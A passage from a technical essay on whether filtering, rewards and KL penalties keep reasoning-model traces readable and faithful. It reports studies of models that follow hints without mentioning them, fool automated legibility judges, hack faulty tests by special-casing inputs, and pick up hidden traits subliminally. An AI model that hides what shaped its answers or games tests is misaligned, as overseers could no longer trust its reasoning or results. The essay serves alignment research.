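The SPAR project also proposes a better test of whether gibberish is useful. Researchers could fine-tune a base model on traces with the gibberish deleted and compare it with one fine-tuned on the unedited traces. If the two were equally accurate, a supervised round could remove the gibberish without reducing accuracy.

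### Filtering for short traces

The most complete comparison of a filter with a reward concerns length. For *Correct, Concise and Complete*, the researchers sampled eight responses per problem from Qwen3-8B and fine-tuned it on the shortest correct one. They then ran 50 iterations of GRPO with a penalty on anything written after the first correct answer:

$$R(y) = R_C(y) - \frac{L(y) - L(y_{\text{first}})}{L(y)}$$

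Here R_C is the reward for correctness and format, L counts tokens, and y_first is the response up to the first correct answer. The penalty applies only to correct responses. If a model reaches the right answer after 6,000 tokens and then uses 2,000 more to check it, the reward drops by 0.25. The penalty doesn't count tokens the model used to correct a wrong answer before reaching the right one.

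In a variant of the method, the supervised stage removes the summary between the trace and the final answer instead of selecting for length. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 8,295 |
| SFT on the shortest correct responses | 69.7% | 7,536 |
| SFT on responses without summaries | 70.1% | 7,475 |
| RL with the length penalty only | 68.8% | 6,303 |
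| SFT on the shortest responses, then RL | 69.0% | 6,344 |
| SFT without summaries, then RL | 68.7% | 5,918 |

Filtering for short responses reduced length by 9%, and RL with the penalty reduced it by 24%. Doing both gave almost the same length as RL alone, so the filter made no lasting difference to average length. Removing summaries had a more lasting effect, leaving responses about 6% shorter than RL alone did. Editing the responses changed their structure, which may be harder for 50 iterations of RL to reverse.

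The filter may also have helped the model answer correctly within a token limit. The researchers counted a correct answer only if it arrived within the limit, and averaged the score over many limits. Filtering followed by RL scored 75.5, compared with 73.2 for RL alone. They did not run RL without the length penalty after the filter, so we don't know whether the filter's effect lasts when the reward ignores length.

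Shorter traces aren't always easier to follow, either. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the first part of a larger model's trace and had them finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer parts and scored each larger model by the small models' average accuracy. The test covered about 84,000 traces from 12 open models.

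Kimi K2 Thinking came first on this test and DeepSeek-R1 third, although their traces were among the longest. Magistral Small had some of the shortest traces and came last. More accurate models tended to score slightly lower, but with only 12 models the correlation (−0.35) could easily be due to chance. A small model is also a poor substitute for a person, who may lose patience with thousands of tokens of repeated checking. Still, a filter that always selects the shortest correct trace could discard explanations that a reader needs.

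### Filters, rewards and KL penalties

A filter acts once per round, and RL can then preserve or undo its effect, whereas a reward acts at every RL step. This is why the reward in DeepSeek's test could keep the language consistent for 5,000 steps. But because the model trains against the reward at every step, it may learn to satisfy it without becoming more readable. The SPAR project cites earlier work in which models easily learned to fool an automated judge of legibility during RL. DeepSeek's word count is harder to fool because it is simple, but it measures only which language the model uses.

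The third tool is the KL penalty in GRPO, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. If the reference stays fixed and the penalty has weight β, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reference is the model from the earlier drift example, 5% of its traces are mixed, and those traces have a 20-point accuracy advantage. If that advantage stays fixed and β is 0.1, the penalty lets the odds of a mixed trace grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the mixed share rises to 28% and stops there. If the developer then makes this new model the reference, the share can rise to 74%, and after another replacement to 96%.

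DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps in an R1-Zero-style run. It explains that a model can move far from its reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. At that rate, a run as long as R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would use 26 references. DeepSeek also set the penalty weight β to only 0.001. With a weight that small, even a one-percentage-point advantage in accuracy could multiply the odds of a mixed trace by about 22,000 before a fixed reference stopped the shift. GRPO rescales its rewards, so this estimate is rough, but a penalty this weak mostly affects how fast the model drifts.

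| Tool | When it acts | What it targets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in a supervised round | Once per round | Any trait the developer can test for in a finished trace | Later RL can undo it |
| Reward for readability | Every RL step | A trait that a formula or judge can score | May cost accuracy, and the model may exploit it |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | Every RL step | Every difference from the reference | Also holds back useful changes |
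| KL penalty, replaced reference | Every RL step | Every difference from the latest reference | Small changes add up |

The KL penalty also doesn't distinguish between style and substance. The SPAR team showed this by reversing the penalty's sign, so that models earned a reward for moving away from the reference model. The models often solved the problem in clear steps and then added hundreds of nonsense characters, which was the easiest way to differ from the reference. The team also tried ordinary penalties of up to 0.1 but didn't report readability for those runs, only accuracy and how well the models followed an instruction to avoid a certain word.

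A developer could use the model saved right after the supervised round as the fixed reference for the KL penalty, and increase the penalty's weight, β. This would pull the model toward the readable style throughout RL, but it would also discourage new ways of reasoning.

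## Whether a readable, accepted trace carries endorsed reasoning

Even if a model's traces stay readable throughout training, they may contain reasoning the developer wouldn't endorse. Most of the filters described so far check that the answer is correct and the trace is tidily formatted. To ensure that the developer would endorse the reasoning, a filter would also have to establish that the steps are sound and that they determined the answer.

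### Correct, readable and sound

Suppose a user asks which of 87, 91, 97 and 119 is prime and adds, "I think it's 97, but I'm not sure." The model picks 91 without that remark, but with it picks 97 and explains that 87 is divisible by 3, 119 is divisible by 7, and 91 only looks prime. The answer is right and the English is clear, but the trace doesn't show why 91 isn't prime or mention the remark that changed the model's answer.

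A careful check of the steps could catch that gap. Now suppose the model also writes that 91 is 7 × 13. The argument is then complete, but the remark may still have determined the answer before the model began writing. The developer can't tell from the text alone and would have to rerun the question without the remark.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes how to collect real traces of this kind. The researchers added nearly the same remark to questions and kept a response if the model answered incorrectly without the remark, answered correctly with it, and didn't mention it in the trace. They rejected only three traces for openly deferring to the user. Every trace they kept would pass a correctness filter, and probably a readability filter too.

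A correctness filter can even make such traces more common. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model with ordinary RL on arithmetic problems that came with a hint, and 75% of the hints were correct. As training went on, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. If an RL checkpoint followed the hint in half its traces, and was right 75% of the time when it did but only 50% of the time when it worked out the answer, 60% of the traces that passed a correctness filter would follow the hint (0.375/0.625).

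Running the RL stage's own checker a second time doesn't identify the responses that exploited its mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that if the checker is the only source of information about correctness, even a complete record of training isn't enough to tell these responses from correct ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) kept 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the task's test file, and about 1.2% of them had cheated.

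### How often models mention what influenced them

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) points out that the process behind a model's answer may be too complex to determine. Researchers therefore usually insert a cue they know can change the answer and check whether the trace mentions it.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Young (2026) summarises in *Lie to Me*, is the best-known test of this kind. The researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, including an expert's opinion and an answer key in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned using the hint 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time. Outcome RL raised these rates modestly, then they levelled off. When RL taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing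 so in fewer than 2% of cases.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and more explicit versions of the hints. Each hint pointed to a wrong option, and Young counted the hint as influential if the model switched to that option. Young then used two methods to check whether the trace acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, any trace with certain keywords counted as acknowledging the hint, and a panel of three models judged the rest.

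| Model | Acknowledged, keywords and panel | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 82.6% | 69.7% |

R1's rate is almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the hosted model. Scores also depend heavily on the judge, and Qwen3.5-27B scores nearly perfectly by one method and mediocre by the other. A developer who used such a judge as a filter would get quite different training data depending on the method.

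The models acknowledged some influences much more often than others. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, they acknowledged using a stolen answer key 79% of the time, but following their own supposed earlier answer only 36% of the time. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 88% of traces but only 29% of final answers, so a filter applied only to final answers would miss most of the evidence.

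Because the hints pointed to wrong answers, a correctness filter would reject almost all of the affected responses. Young's results therefore measure how candid the models are, not how many unfaithful traces reach a training set. They also can't isolate the effect of a supervised round, because the models whose training method Young lists simply as "RL" range from 39.7% to 89.9%, and R1's entry leaves out its supervised rounds. A direct test would give the same hinted questions to a model before and after such a round.

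More recent evidence is somewhat reassuring. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) covers 11 models and hints that take some work to decode, such as an answer hidden in modular arithmetic. For every model and hint type, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it was at most 30%. The models tended to decode the hint openly even when they could have done so silently. However, the prompts didn't ask them to conceal anything, and RL that rewards a shortcut may change what they write. Silent influence was also uncommon in Young's test, where about 3,100 of nearly 30,000 runs with a written hint (roughly 10%) ended in an unacknowledged switch.

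A model may still settle on its answer before it writes the trace. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which a probe of the model's internal activations, applied before the first word of the trace, predicted whether the model used a hint as well as another model did after reading the whole trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar findings that models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. A person who approves every step of such a trace may be approving an argument for the answer rather than the process that produced it.

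### Readable traces and useful training data

Selecting or writing traces that people find easy to follow may also make the supervised round less effective. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested this on questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. They collected DeepSeek-R1's traces for the questions it answered correctly, then had GPT-4o-mini summarize each trace in under 100 words and, separately, explain its reasoning. A program produced a fourth set by extracting the relevant facts from each passage, so the steps were correct by construction.

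The team fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters on each type of trace. It also recruited 100 people, 25 for each type, to rate five examples each on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Type of trace | Easy to follow at each step | Consistent with the given facts | Mental demand | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.46 | 3.34 | 4.65 | Best on three of four models |
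| Summary of R1's trace | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.87 | Usually in between |
| Explanation of R1's trace | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 | Usually in between |
| Written by a program | 4.84 | 4.84 | 2.31 | Lower than with the other three |

Most of the models did best when trained on the traces people liked least, and worst when trained on the ones people liked most. Training on deliberately incorrect traces worked about as badly as training on the program's correct traces. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a companion paper, concludes that sound, readable steps can limit a model's accuracy.

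That conclusion may be too strong, because the four types of trace differ greatly in length and style as well as in readability. R1's traces include searching and checking, which a 100-word summary leaves out, and a model that learns to write short traces has fewer tokens in which to work out an answer. A filter that selected the clearest of R1's own traces would keep the searching and checking, but Bhambri and colleagues did not test such a filter. They also did not follow the fine-tuning with RL. Cai and colleagues found on logic puzzles that RL can correct much of what a model learns from wrong traces.

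Participants judged whether the reasoning was consistent with the passage, which is closer to soundness. They couldn't judge faithfulness in the sense used here, because they had no way to know whether the reasoning had determined R1's answer. The summaries were probably rated higher because they left out R1's false starts, which were part of how R1 reached the answer.

### Traits that leave no visible sign in the text

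A filter can only select for features it can detect. In experiments on subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced in 2025, models acquired traits from text that showed no visible sign of them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a second copy of the original model on the rest. This student never sees the instruction about cats, but it names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before fine-tuning.

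*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original filter removed 23–38% of the number sequences and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted traits through code and reasoning traces. Transmission required the teacher and student to share a base model or behave very similarly.

A simple calculation shows why a shared base matters. Let θ₀ be the base weights, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + δ, where δ is a small change that produced the trait. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. If J is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, and the step is

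$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the direction of δ, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever prompts the researchers use. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because its slopes are different.

Self-generated supervised rounds normally meet the shared-base condition, because the RL checkpoint and the model being trained come from the same base. This holds even if the developer restarts from the base weights, in which case δ is the whole change made by the intervening training. But the calculation is only a rough guide to a real round, because a long RL stage may change the weights too much for it to apply, and filtering the teacher's outputs means the student imitates only some of them.

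Skills can spread in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes fine-tuning a Qwen model until it counted letters with 97.6% accuracy, then training a fresh copy of the original model on its answers to unrelated instructions. The copy got better at counting letters but stayed far below its teacher. A Nemotron model trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. The experiment is an extreme case of the distillation reading, since the training text had nothing to do with counting letters.

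The shared base may not be necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differ in starting weights, pretraining text, size and architecture. The disagreement matters little in practice for a model trained on its own outputs.

A more important objection is that the effect may depend on a particular way of fine-tuning. Most experiments on open-weight models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added matrix. The rank r sets how flexible the addition is:

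$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

B and A are the trained matrices, and α sets the size of the update. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. When the test used the same system prompt as the fine-tuning, rank-32 students of a Qwen teacher with a preference for wolves named wolves 50.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Without that prompt, the students' rate was 12.9%.

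*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also ties the effect to low-rank training but, by Vo and colleagues' account, treats this as a clue to how the effect works rather than a reason to dismiss it. Cloud and colleagues found strong transfer in OpenAI's models using the company's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. A developer who updates all the weights has less reason to worry about invisible traits, based on the evidence from open models. The need for matching prompts offers less protection, because a supervised round often uses the same prompt format that users will encounter.

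The traces in a supervised round after RL are long and on topic, so most habits can pass through their visible text, without any hidden signal, if the filter doesn't test for them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that attributed much of the hidden transfer to a few tokens where teachers with different traits would have written something different. Leaving those tokens out of the loss removed most of the effect. But to find them, the developer has to know which trait to look for and have a model without it for comparison.

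### Learning to cheat from honest solutions

Reasoning can also transmit a trait when it leads to an acceptable result. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an example. GPT-4o-mini received coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A model can pass the wrong test only by "hacking", or adding a special case for that input.

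The researchers added a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. The model hacked 28% of the time with this prompt. They sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones, and checked by hand that no hacks remained, which left 146 training examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, once with the system prompt and once without it.

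Fine-tuning reduced hacking when the prompt was left in place, but when the prompt was removed, the model hacked much more than before, even though every solution it had trained on was honest. The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded those solutions. Half of the traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. In one trace, the model considers adding a condition to get around a faulty test, then decides to write the correct logic first. Without the prompt to account for this attention to tests, fine-tuning taught the model to bring them up unprompted.

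The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. After training without the prompt, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less. Every model still hacked more than it did after training with the prompt. Subliminal learning can't explain the whole effect, since the visible reasoning influenced other models too.

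Most supervised rounds resemble the version in which hacking fell, because the model trains on the same prompts it answered. That drop in hacking is evidence that filtering on outcomes can work. The harmful version is closer to a pipeline that changes the prompt between sampling and training, as STaR does when it deletes the hint and MiniMax did when it left expert instructions out of its examples. MiniMax did this because dropping a good instruction should spread a good habit by the same mechanism. The risk is greatest when the original prompt encouraged reasoning that the developer would not want elsewhere.

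An RL stage could have a similar effect to the hacking prompt if it rewarded attention to the tests. The checkpoint would then write suspicious reasoning even on problems it solved honestly, and a filter on the solution would accept those traces. The prompt would not change before SFT, so the round might only preserve the habit. The researchers used no RL and did not test this. They agreed with commenters that training on the solutions alone, or on rewritten reasoning, would help show whether the traces caused the increase.

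### Filtering the reasoning steps

The obvious remedy is to check the reasoning steps as well as the answer, and the best evidence that this can work comes from RL. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to explain decisions by citing the features that determined them, in a setting that allowed exact checks of the explanation. With that exact check as the reward, 150 steps of RL raised the average score on unseen cases from 0.731 to 0.871. Rewarding only the outcome gave no training signal in 137 of the 150 steps, and the score fell to 0.714.

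Weaker checks worked less well. One tested only whether the cited features were sufficient to explain the decision, and the model learned to cite unnecessary ones. In one explanation, it cited eight features when three were enough. Neither its score on this check nor the length of its explanations revealed the problem.

A filter with the same blind spot would also accept padded explanations, although the model would have fewer chances to exploit it. These researchers did not use their check as a filter. Developers who check steps, such as MiniMax, which uses a rubric, haven't reported the effect.

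Checking the steps also doesn't ensure that a trace is faithful, as the complete argument about 91 and 97 shows. A developer could test for outside influence by sampling each problem again with any hint removed and discarding answers that change. This would require more sampling and would only work for influences the developer can identify.

Rejecting traces for mentioning a shortcut would teach the next model to take shortcuts less often, but also to stop mentioning the ones it takes. Suppose 20% of correct traces rely on a hint, and three quarters of those mention it. The filter removes 15 traces in every 100 and leaves 85, of which 5 used the hint without mentioning it. Hint use falls from 20% to about 6%, but none of the remaining cases mentions the hint. Replacing the rejected traces with honest attempts at the same problems would not solve this, because those 5 traces would still be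 in the data.

### Rewriting traces

If a trace is sound but hard to read, or contains suspicious asides, a developer can rewrite it before training. DeepSeek did this for R1's cold start. In the closest controlled test, Bhambri and colleagues found that rewritten traces were easier to read but usually less effective for training. They tested summaries and explanations, and a lighter edit that preserves every step might reduce effectiveness less.

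Rewriting can also make the text a less faithful account of the computation behind it. When GPT-4o-mini explains an answer that R1 has already found, it is arguing for a known conclusion. It may remove a mistaken step that mattered or add a reason that R1 never used. The rewritten trace is easier to approve of but gives the reader less information about how R1 reached the answer.

Training on rewritten traces doesn't necessarily make the next model unfaithful. Faithfulness depends on how a model uses its trace, and the model may come to rely on the rewritten steps. It may also learn to write a neat justification for an answer it reached some other way. To find out, researchers would have to fine-tune one model on original traces and another on rewritten ones, then compare how often each model's trace mentions a hint it used. Bhambri and colleagues measured only accuracy and people's ratings.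 *Faithfulness as Information Flow* instead changed the RL updates to encourage faithfulness, and the model's reasoning became more faithful on the hinted arithmetic problems. Encouraging faithfulness during RL, before the checkpoint writes any training data, may be more promising than editing its traces later.

### Restarting from the base model

Vo and colleagues tested whether restarts remove hidden traits by running ten rounds of subliminal learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that expressed a preference for owls and had it write 30,000 number sequences. They removed everything except digits and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on what remained. That copy wrote the data for the next fresh copy, and so on.

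The first model named owls in every response to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% one round later and to 21.1% after ten rounds. The original model never named owls in 300 responses. Restarting therefore removed much of the preference, mostly in the first round, but some remained after ten restarts and ten filters.

The preference could also be present without appearing in a model's responses. Without the default system prompt, the tenth-round models never mentioned owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the preference. Adding that shift to the original model's activations, also without the prompt, made it name owls in about a fifth of responses at the strongest setting.

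These numbers come from conditions that favoured transfer. The researchers chose two of the three starting models because an unusually large share of those models' output passed the filter. Across eight models with the same training, that share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a chain whose first model wrote mostly words, too little data passed the filter to transmit the preference. The experiment also used low-rank training, where subliminal effects are strongest. It had no RL between rounds, however, and RL could reinforce the trait.

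*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes a similar experiment with visible traits, including flattery, hopelessness and misalignment. The researchers gave a model each trait and then trained repeatedly on its own outputs. According to Vo and colleagues, the researchers also restarted from the base model each round, and the traits generally faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the writing got worse. Vo and colleagues propose repeating their own experiment without restarts to measure how much of the fading the restarts cause.
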